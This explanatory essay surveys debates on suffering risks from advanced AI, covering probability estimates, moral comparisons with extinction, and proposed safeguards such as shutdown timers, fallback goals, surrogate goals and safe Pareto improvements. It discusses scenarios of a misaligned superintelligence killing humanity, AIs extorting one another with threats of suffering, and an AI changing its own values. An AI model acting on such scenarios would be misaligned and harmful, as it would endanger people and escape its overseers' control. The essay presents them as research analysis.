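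Daniel argues that the case for s-risks is not a version of Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal considered the argument that hell is so bad that people should try to avoid it however unlikely they think it is. Daniel replies that this argument relies on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, which are no evidence for one kind of hell over another. Concern about s-risks is based instead on scientific theories and general knowledge of how the world works. He says such reasoning "could in principle justify concluding that s-risk is not negligibly small".

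That is enough to escape Pascal's wager, but it is much weaker than the original claim. A one-in-a-thousand chance is not negligible when the stakes are high, but it is a hundred times smaller than the chance of AI-related extinction for someone who puts that at 10 percent. Daniel falls back on arguing that people who worry about AI-related extinction but not about s-risks bear the burden of proof. They can meet it by naming an extra assumption that s-risks require and that they doubt, such as that an AI's worker programs would feel anything.

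### Reasons for optimism and the replies

Sotala and Gloor begin the opposing case with Bostrom's 2003 argument that a civilization able to colonize space on a massive scale could probably also give its inhabitants lives worth living. People want the future to go well for themselves and others, and hardly anyone wants it to go badly for its own sake. Bostrom later accepted that technology and evolutionary pressure could together eliminate "all forms of being worth caring about". Sotala and Gloor add that having the means to prevent suffering doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. An estimated 795 million people were going hungry while a third of the world's food went to waste. Advances in seafaring also enabled traders to ship close to 12 million Africans into slavery.

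Ben West argued in 2017 that people are "not evil, just lazy". They tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, and they can drop it when something easier comes along. Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells could reduce the demand for factory farming. Some shoppers already pay extra for products they believe are less cruel, and no large group does so for crueler ones. A weak moral preference might therefore be enough to make people choose the kinder option once it costs about the same.

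Technology doesn't always make the easy option kinder. Synthetic vitamins, for example, made it possible to keep chickens indoors for their entire lives. West grants that the argument isn't decisive, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that the efficient way to make games with sentient characters might involve suffering. Competition can also stop companies from treating workers well, if a company that spends even slightly more to do so loses out to one that doesn't. Even if better technology eventually removes every reason for cruelty, a civilization spread across many stars could pass the 2017 threshold before that happens.

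Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a weak bias toward benevolence would decide the overall balance of pleasure and pain. He imagined computers that do nothing but generate as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible per unit of energy, and expected the two kinds to be equally efficient. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of energy. It uses 1 unit on computers optimized for pleasure, someone uses 0.1 on computers optimized for pain, and the rest goes to ordinary life. If the optimized computers produce 1,000 units of feeling per unit of energy and ordinary life produces 1, the computers will generate 1,000 units of pleasure and 100 of pain. Even if everyone living an ordinary life were miserable, that would add only about 99 units of suffering, leaving pleasure ahead by about 800.

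Sotala and Gloor accept that this could make net suffering outcomes unlikely, unless a singleton without compassion prevents anyone from producing the pleasure. But they think the same technology makes astronomical suffering outcomes more likely, because someone might create optimized pain to extort others. In the example, there are nearly 200 units of suffering no matter how much pleasure exists elsewhere.

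Knutsson (2017) doubts that it makes sense to compare how much energy pleasure and pain take to produce. Nobody could work out whether a unit of fear takes more energy than a unit of pride without first knowing what the units were, and pleasure and pain raise a similar problem. One proposal is to count the smallest differences that a subject can notice, but a machine might produce many of these without suffering especially severely. Knutsson adds that even if pleasure and pain had equal output per unit of energy, the hardware for pain might take fewer resources to create.

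Sotala and Gloor cite a review of evidence from humans by Baumeister and colleagues, which concluded that bad experiences affect the mind more than good ones, although enough good events can make up for them. Evolution may explain this, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in one moment of danger, but no single meal or mating brings a gain of that size. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that if creatures act mainly to relieve needs and desires, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, and nothing good would be as intense as the worst suffering.

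Althaus and Gloor concede that the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They reject the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them, because nobody knows enough about the future to be so confident. They also note that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios, so a typical future may be worse than the average.

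### Net welfare and s-risk

Caviola and Saad's respondents were also cautiously optimistic. The survey asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They rated the expected net welfare of all digital minds existing ten years after that, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Among the 52 who answered, the median was 5.0 and the mean 4.4, and 20 percent expected net welfare to be negative. Some thought developers would design minds to be happy, perhaps because happier minds would be more productive or easier to sell. Others expected developers to aim for usefulness and neglect welfare, or feared that training itself would be painful.

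None of this gives the probability of an s-risk. The 20 percent is a share of respondents, and a rating in expectation averages over many possible futures, so someone could answer 5 and still see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Net welfare also subtracts suffering from happiness, whereas the 2017 definition of an s-risk counts only suffering, so an s-risk can occur even when happiness far outweighs suffering. Conversely, a million mildly unhappy digital assistants would have negative net welfare but far too little suffering to count as an s-risk.

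Ten years may also be too soon for suffering on this scale. The median respondent expected digital minds to have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, and of a trillion humans within ten. A few expected this to take centuries or never happen. Even if a trillion digital minds all suffered, there would only be as many of them as the land animals that people kill for meat over about 14 years.

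## Whether preventing suffering risks should come first

Daniel warns against the argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst risks, and that the best thing to do is therefore to prevent s-risks. He doesn't accuse anyone of having made this argument, but he thinks the first premise is false on almost any set of values. "Worst" here refers only to scope and severity, while the good that someone can do about a risk also depends on its probability, its tractability (how far extra work would reduce it) and its neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it). If nobody could do anything about s-risks, working on them would be pointless however bad they were.

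Daniel's evidence for tractability and his evidence for neglectedness concern different work. To show that people can reduce s-risks, he points to existing work on AI safety and policy, some of which also reduces the risk of extinction. To show that the field is neglected, he says his own institute was the only one he knew of that focused explicitly on s-risks. So he could show the usefulness only of work that others were doing anyway, and most of the neglected work didn't exist yet. He suggests that a neglected field may offer easy wins, which is plausible but unproven.

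The first premise could also be read as a claim about values, that people should give priority to avoiding the worst outcomes, but Daniel sets this reading aside. One such rule is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom rejected it because he took extinction to be the worst case, so people following the rule would act as though extinction were coming and might as well just enjoy themselves. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so following maximin would mean trying to avoid those instead. They think maximin may not differ much in practice from Bostrom's own rule, maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

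The two rules can conflict, though. Suppose plan A has a 90 percent chance of an OK outcome and a 10 percent chance of extinction, while plan B has a 91 percent chance of an OK outcome and a 9 percent chance of a global hellscape. Maxipok ranks B higher because it treats every catastrophe as the same kind of failure. Maximin ranks A higher, and would do so even if B's chance of a hellscape were one in a trillion. Taking both probability and badness into account requires deciding how much worse a hellscape is than extinction.

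### How moral views rank suffering and extinction

Sotala and Gloor go through several moral views, which have different implications for that comparison:

| View | Central idea | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Happiness and suffering count equally, so 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad | Astronomical suffering may be an acceptable price for even more happiness, but pan-generational net suffering never is |
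| Rights-based views | People, and perhaps animals, have rights that others must respect | Hellish conditions violate rights, such as the autonomy of a mind that cannot escape; there is no fixed ranking against extinction |
| Prioritarianism | Helping someone matters more the worse off they are | If the priority is strong enough, ending hellish lives comes before creating good ones |
| "Making people happy, not happy people" | Helping existing people matters more than creating new happy ones | Missing out on future happy lives is no great loss, but killing people who are alive now can still be terrible |
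| Torture cannot be counterbalanced | No amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering | A large happy majority doesn't justify a tortured minority |
| Happiness as the absence of suffering | Pleasure is good only because it relieves craving and discomfort | Creating happy beings has no value in itself |

A future in which 99 of every 100 minds are happy and one lives in hellish conditions scores 98 per 100 minds on Sotala and Gloor's scale, far better than the zero of an empty universe. If a hellish life is *w* times as bad as a happy life is good, the score is 99 − *w*, and the empty universe is better once *w* exceeds 99. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for torture would judge the empty universe better however small the unhappy share is.

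All these people can agree that the future would be better if the hundredth mind were happy too. Sotala and Gloor expect little controversy about this, and they recommend looking for measures that reduce one of the two risks without increasing the other. The claim that s-risks should take priority over extinction risks is much more controversial, and their survey of moral views can't establish it, because they deliberately leave out intuitions that point the other way. They also mention that philosophers have found it remarkably hard to build an acceptable theory around the idea that creating happy people is neutral. Two versions of the idea avoid this problem, but they imply that a new life is neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire.

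### The break-even point

In a 2017 online discussion of Daniel's essay, one reader argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, so perhaps everyone should focus on s-risks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available measures against them were perhaps 10 times less effective.

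Let *p* be the probability of extinction, *e* the share of that risk that a given amount of work removes, and *X* the badness of extinction. The work then does *p* × *e* × *X* of good. Under the guesses above, the same amount of work on s-risks, with badness *S*, does (*p*/100) × (*e*/10) × *S*, or *p* × *e* × *S*/1,000. So preventing s-risks should come first only if *S* is more than 1,000 times *X*.

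If a good future is worth +1, extinction 0, and a hellish future with equally many minds −*w*, then extinction loses 1 relative to the good future and the hellish future loses 1 + *w*. For a classical utilitarian *w* is 1, so the hellish future is only twice as bad as extinction, and on Christiano's guesses work on extinction does 500 times as much good as work on s-risks. On those guesses, s-risks come first only if *w* is above 999. But if s-risks were half as likely as extinction and equally easy to reduce, which is closer to Daniel's view of the probabilities, the two kinds of work would be equally valuable even to a classical utilitarian. The ranking depends heavily on numbers that both men guessed at or left vague.

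Christiano also distrusted the million-to-one figure, which can come from averaging ratios across different moral views. Someone might think it equally likely that a hellscape is a million times worse than extinction and that extinction is a million times worse than a hellscape. Averaging the ratios then makes each about 500,000 times as bad as the other. The averages contradict each other because they don't use a common unit.

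He also questioned the intuitions behind suffering-focused ethics. Animals usually prefer to go on living even at the risk of extreme pain. Suffering-focused utilitarians tend to dismiss this preference as a product of evolution, but the horror of intense suffering has a similar origin, so the same reasoning would discredit it as a guide to what matters.

Gloor, a coauthor of the paper who took part in the discussion, was confident that s-risks should come first only for people who think reducing suffering matters much more than promoting happiness. Gloor thought extinction was probably still the more important risk for those persuaded by Shulman's argument that pleasure and pain are equally efficient to produce. Gloor later estimated very roughly that extreme suffering would have to count about 100 times as much as extreme happiness for suffering to come first, or perhaps 1,000 times to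 be cautious, but added that there are no proper units for comparing them. On this view, a classical utilitarian should usually put preventing extinction first.

### Whether hating suffering invites threats

Christiano thought optimized suffering mattered most, and conflict seemed to him the only plausible cause of it among the routes to astronomical suffering that Daniel described. Threats to cause suffering work only on those who hate it, so civilizations that hate suffering could be the reason most of it occurs. He concluded that a person who cares only about suffering should not want more civilizations, including ours, to reach maturity.

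The computer engineer Wei Dai thought it equally plausible that such civilizations reduce suffering overall, for instance by stopping suffering that began with aliens. In Dai's view, humanity knows too little about ethics and decision theory to answer the question now and should survive until it can. A well-designed superintelligence could consider the question at leisure and change course if necessary. Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but not for someone fully committed to a suffering-focused view. Gloor saw a risk in waiting, because some parts of an AI's design might have to be exactly right from the start.

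In 2018 Gloor argued that preventing pandemics and nuclear wars makes it somewhat more likely that people will settle space, which makes astronomical suffering possible. Gloor thought this effect was limited because there was at least an 80 percent chance that such a catastrophe would only delay settlement. Gloor still opposed any attempt to increase extinction risk, arguing that suffering-focused people should cooperate with the many others who want humanity to survive. AI was a special case because a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone and then settle space itself, so preventing that might reduce the risks of both extinction and astronomical suffering.

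### Safeguards and their weak points

Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment work as the first safeguard, since an AI that shares human values should try to prevent astronomical suffering. They also favor efforts to avoid arms races, which could lead developers to neglect alignment. But Gloor has since argued that progress on alignment could turn complete failures into flawed realizations, some of which could be worse. It is therefore hard to say whether a little more alignment work increases or decreases s-risks.

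Fail-safe designs aim only to limit the damage if alignment fails. Making an AI that avoids a terrible future seems much easier than making one that creates the best possible future, because the best future may depend on getting a huge number of details right. The AI's task could be, for example, to give people more time to solve alignment. Daniel's toy example is a superintelligence that shuts down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI could kill everyone long before then, but it would prevent suffering that lasts for millions of years.

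An AI could also have a fallback goal, a simpler goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. Its designers would have to agree on the checks, make sure the switch happened at the right time, and choose the fallback goal carefully. In a world with several superintelligences, a fallback goal of reducing suffering would expose the AI to extortion by the others, even though it seems an obvious choice.

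Yudkowsky proposed keeping an AI's design far from any design that would cause extreme suffering. If an AI had a complete formula, *V*, for what humans value and tried to maximize it, a single misplaced minus sign would make it maximize −*V* instead, which could mean creating whatever people most want to avoid. Under the proposal, the AI would never be given a complete formula. It would then lack the information to work out which states people consider worse than death, so reversing its goal wouldn't lead it to them. The AI would also be harder to extort. The proposal conflicts with the most ambitious kind of alignment, in which the AI learns human values in full, so developers would have to give up or postpone some of the hoped-for benefits.

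The remaining proposals are for research. Studying what suffering consists of, in brains and in algorithms, could show how likely suffering subroutines are. It might also show whether engineers could build minds that never suffer and are motivated instead by differences between more and less pleasant states, which the philosopher David Pearce calls "gradients of bliss". To address extortion, Sotala and Gloor recommend research in economics, game theory and decision theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since taken up this work.

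### Safe Pareto improvements

Besides the work on personas, the center's research page lists a second main agenda, on safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The formal definition also allows some of them to be merely no worse off.

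Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of some resource. Each binds a successor to demand 60 units before it can see that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120, so bargaining fails and the successors go to war. If the war destroys half the resource and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each gets 25 units on average. Suppose instead that they had agreed beforehand to simulate the war if bargaining failed, and to honor the result. The winner would get all 100 units, so each side would get 50 on average. Neither side has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair division, and if their demands had been compatible, the agreement would have changed nothing. But the simulation would have to leave out conscious soldiers, or it would itself be mind crime.

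Another example, a surrogate goal, addresses the weakness in the fallback goal. An AI that hates torture could build a successor that also hates torture but objects slightly more to something harmless, such as the building of a particular statue. An extortionist would then do better to threaten to build the statue, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. For this to work, the successor has to give in to threats about the statue as readily as it would to threats of torture. Otherwise the extortionist would go back to threatening torture.

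An AI may have reasons to refuse an arrangement even if it benefits everyone. If failed bargaining would do less harm, each side may be tempted to demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. An AI might therefore agree only if it could verify that the other side's demands would have been the same if it hadn't agreed, which means checking what the other side would have done in a situation that never arose. The two sides might also insist on different improvements and end up bargaining over those.

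Developers could rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, a seemingly sensible ban on an AI changing its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but isn't confident enough to rely on that when the stakes are so high.

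This work is at an early stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group published the agenda in April and has begun testing whether current AI models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. The group also says that "very limited capacity" is holding back progress. It set out to raise $400,000 for its 2026 budget. Part of its research examines whether its own proposals could backfire.

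### Later assessments

*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) divides the case for prioritizing s-risks into three premises. The first is longtermism, the view that the effects of people's actions on the very long-term future matter most. The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict those effects, and later generations may undo them or be better placed to solve the problems themselves. Baumann answers that people can at least save money for better opportunities, or try to improve the state of civilization one or two centuries from now.

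Some researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have since given this objection more weight. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the center lists among its research, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues develop the idea that people should set aside consequences they have no clue about. They argue that this favors helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future.

Baumann's second premise is a focus on suffering. Critics can object on moral grounds, since happiness may outweigh suffering, or on factual grounds, since better technology may leave little suffering to prevent. Baumann sees the rapid growth of factory farming as a reason for pessimism. He also argues that if the future looks bad enough, even people without suffering-focused values should prioritize preventing harm.

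The third premise is that preventing the worst outcomes is the most effective way to reduce future suffering. For example, if a future that resembles the present contains 1 unit of suffering and an s-risk contains a million, removing a one-in-10,000 chance of the s-risk prevents 100 units on average, while making the ordinary future free of suffering prevents only 1. But the same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-billion chance if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, which brings back the problem of Pascal's wager. Baumann is also unsure how much of the expected suffering lies in the worst futures and how much in average ones. Baumann accepts moderate versions of all three premises and concludes that further work on s-risks is valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

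Gloor has become more explicit about the field's weaknesses. People trying to do good usually start with a known problem and look for a solution, but the founders of s-risk work started with a kind of outcome that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values and then looked for ways it might happen. People who search for reasons to worry are likely to find some and overrate them, and the search doesn't show whether anyone can help. Reducing s-risks also requires forecasting what happens after advanced AI arrives.

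Gloor still thinks progress is possible, because an agent tends to keep pursuing its goals as circumstances change. Influencing the goals of the first powerful AIs could therefore have lasting effects, and doing so wouldn't require a detailed forecast of the future. But it would require understanding how those systems work, and Gloor thinks alignment researchers are better placed to do that than s-risk specialists.

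*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025, *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*) approaches the question through the ethics of risk instead of adding up happiness and suffering. Exposing someone to a risk of great harm is especially hard to justify if they haven't consented and someone else gets the benefit. It is even harder to justify if the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't relieve anything bad. For example, it may be right to drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to the hospital, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but it isn't right to drive that way just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

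Knutsson argues that settling space to create happy lives resembles the second case. The people who would suffer in a bad future are probably not the ones who would have been happy in a good one, so they bear the risk with no chance of the benefit. Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

The argument is strongest against creating new happy beings for their own sake. Preventing extinction also saves the lives of people who already exist, and that isn't a pure benefit. Knutsson accepts that these deaths matter as much as any other deaths, but gives no extra weight to the end of the species. If a small danger to pedestrians is acceptable to spare one person chronic pain, a small increase in s-risk might be acceptable to save eight billion lives. That depends on how small the increase is and how bad the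 suffering would be, so Knutsson's approach still requires the estimates that Daniel and Christiano disagreed about.
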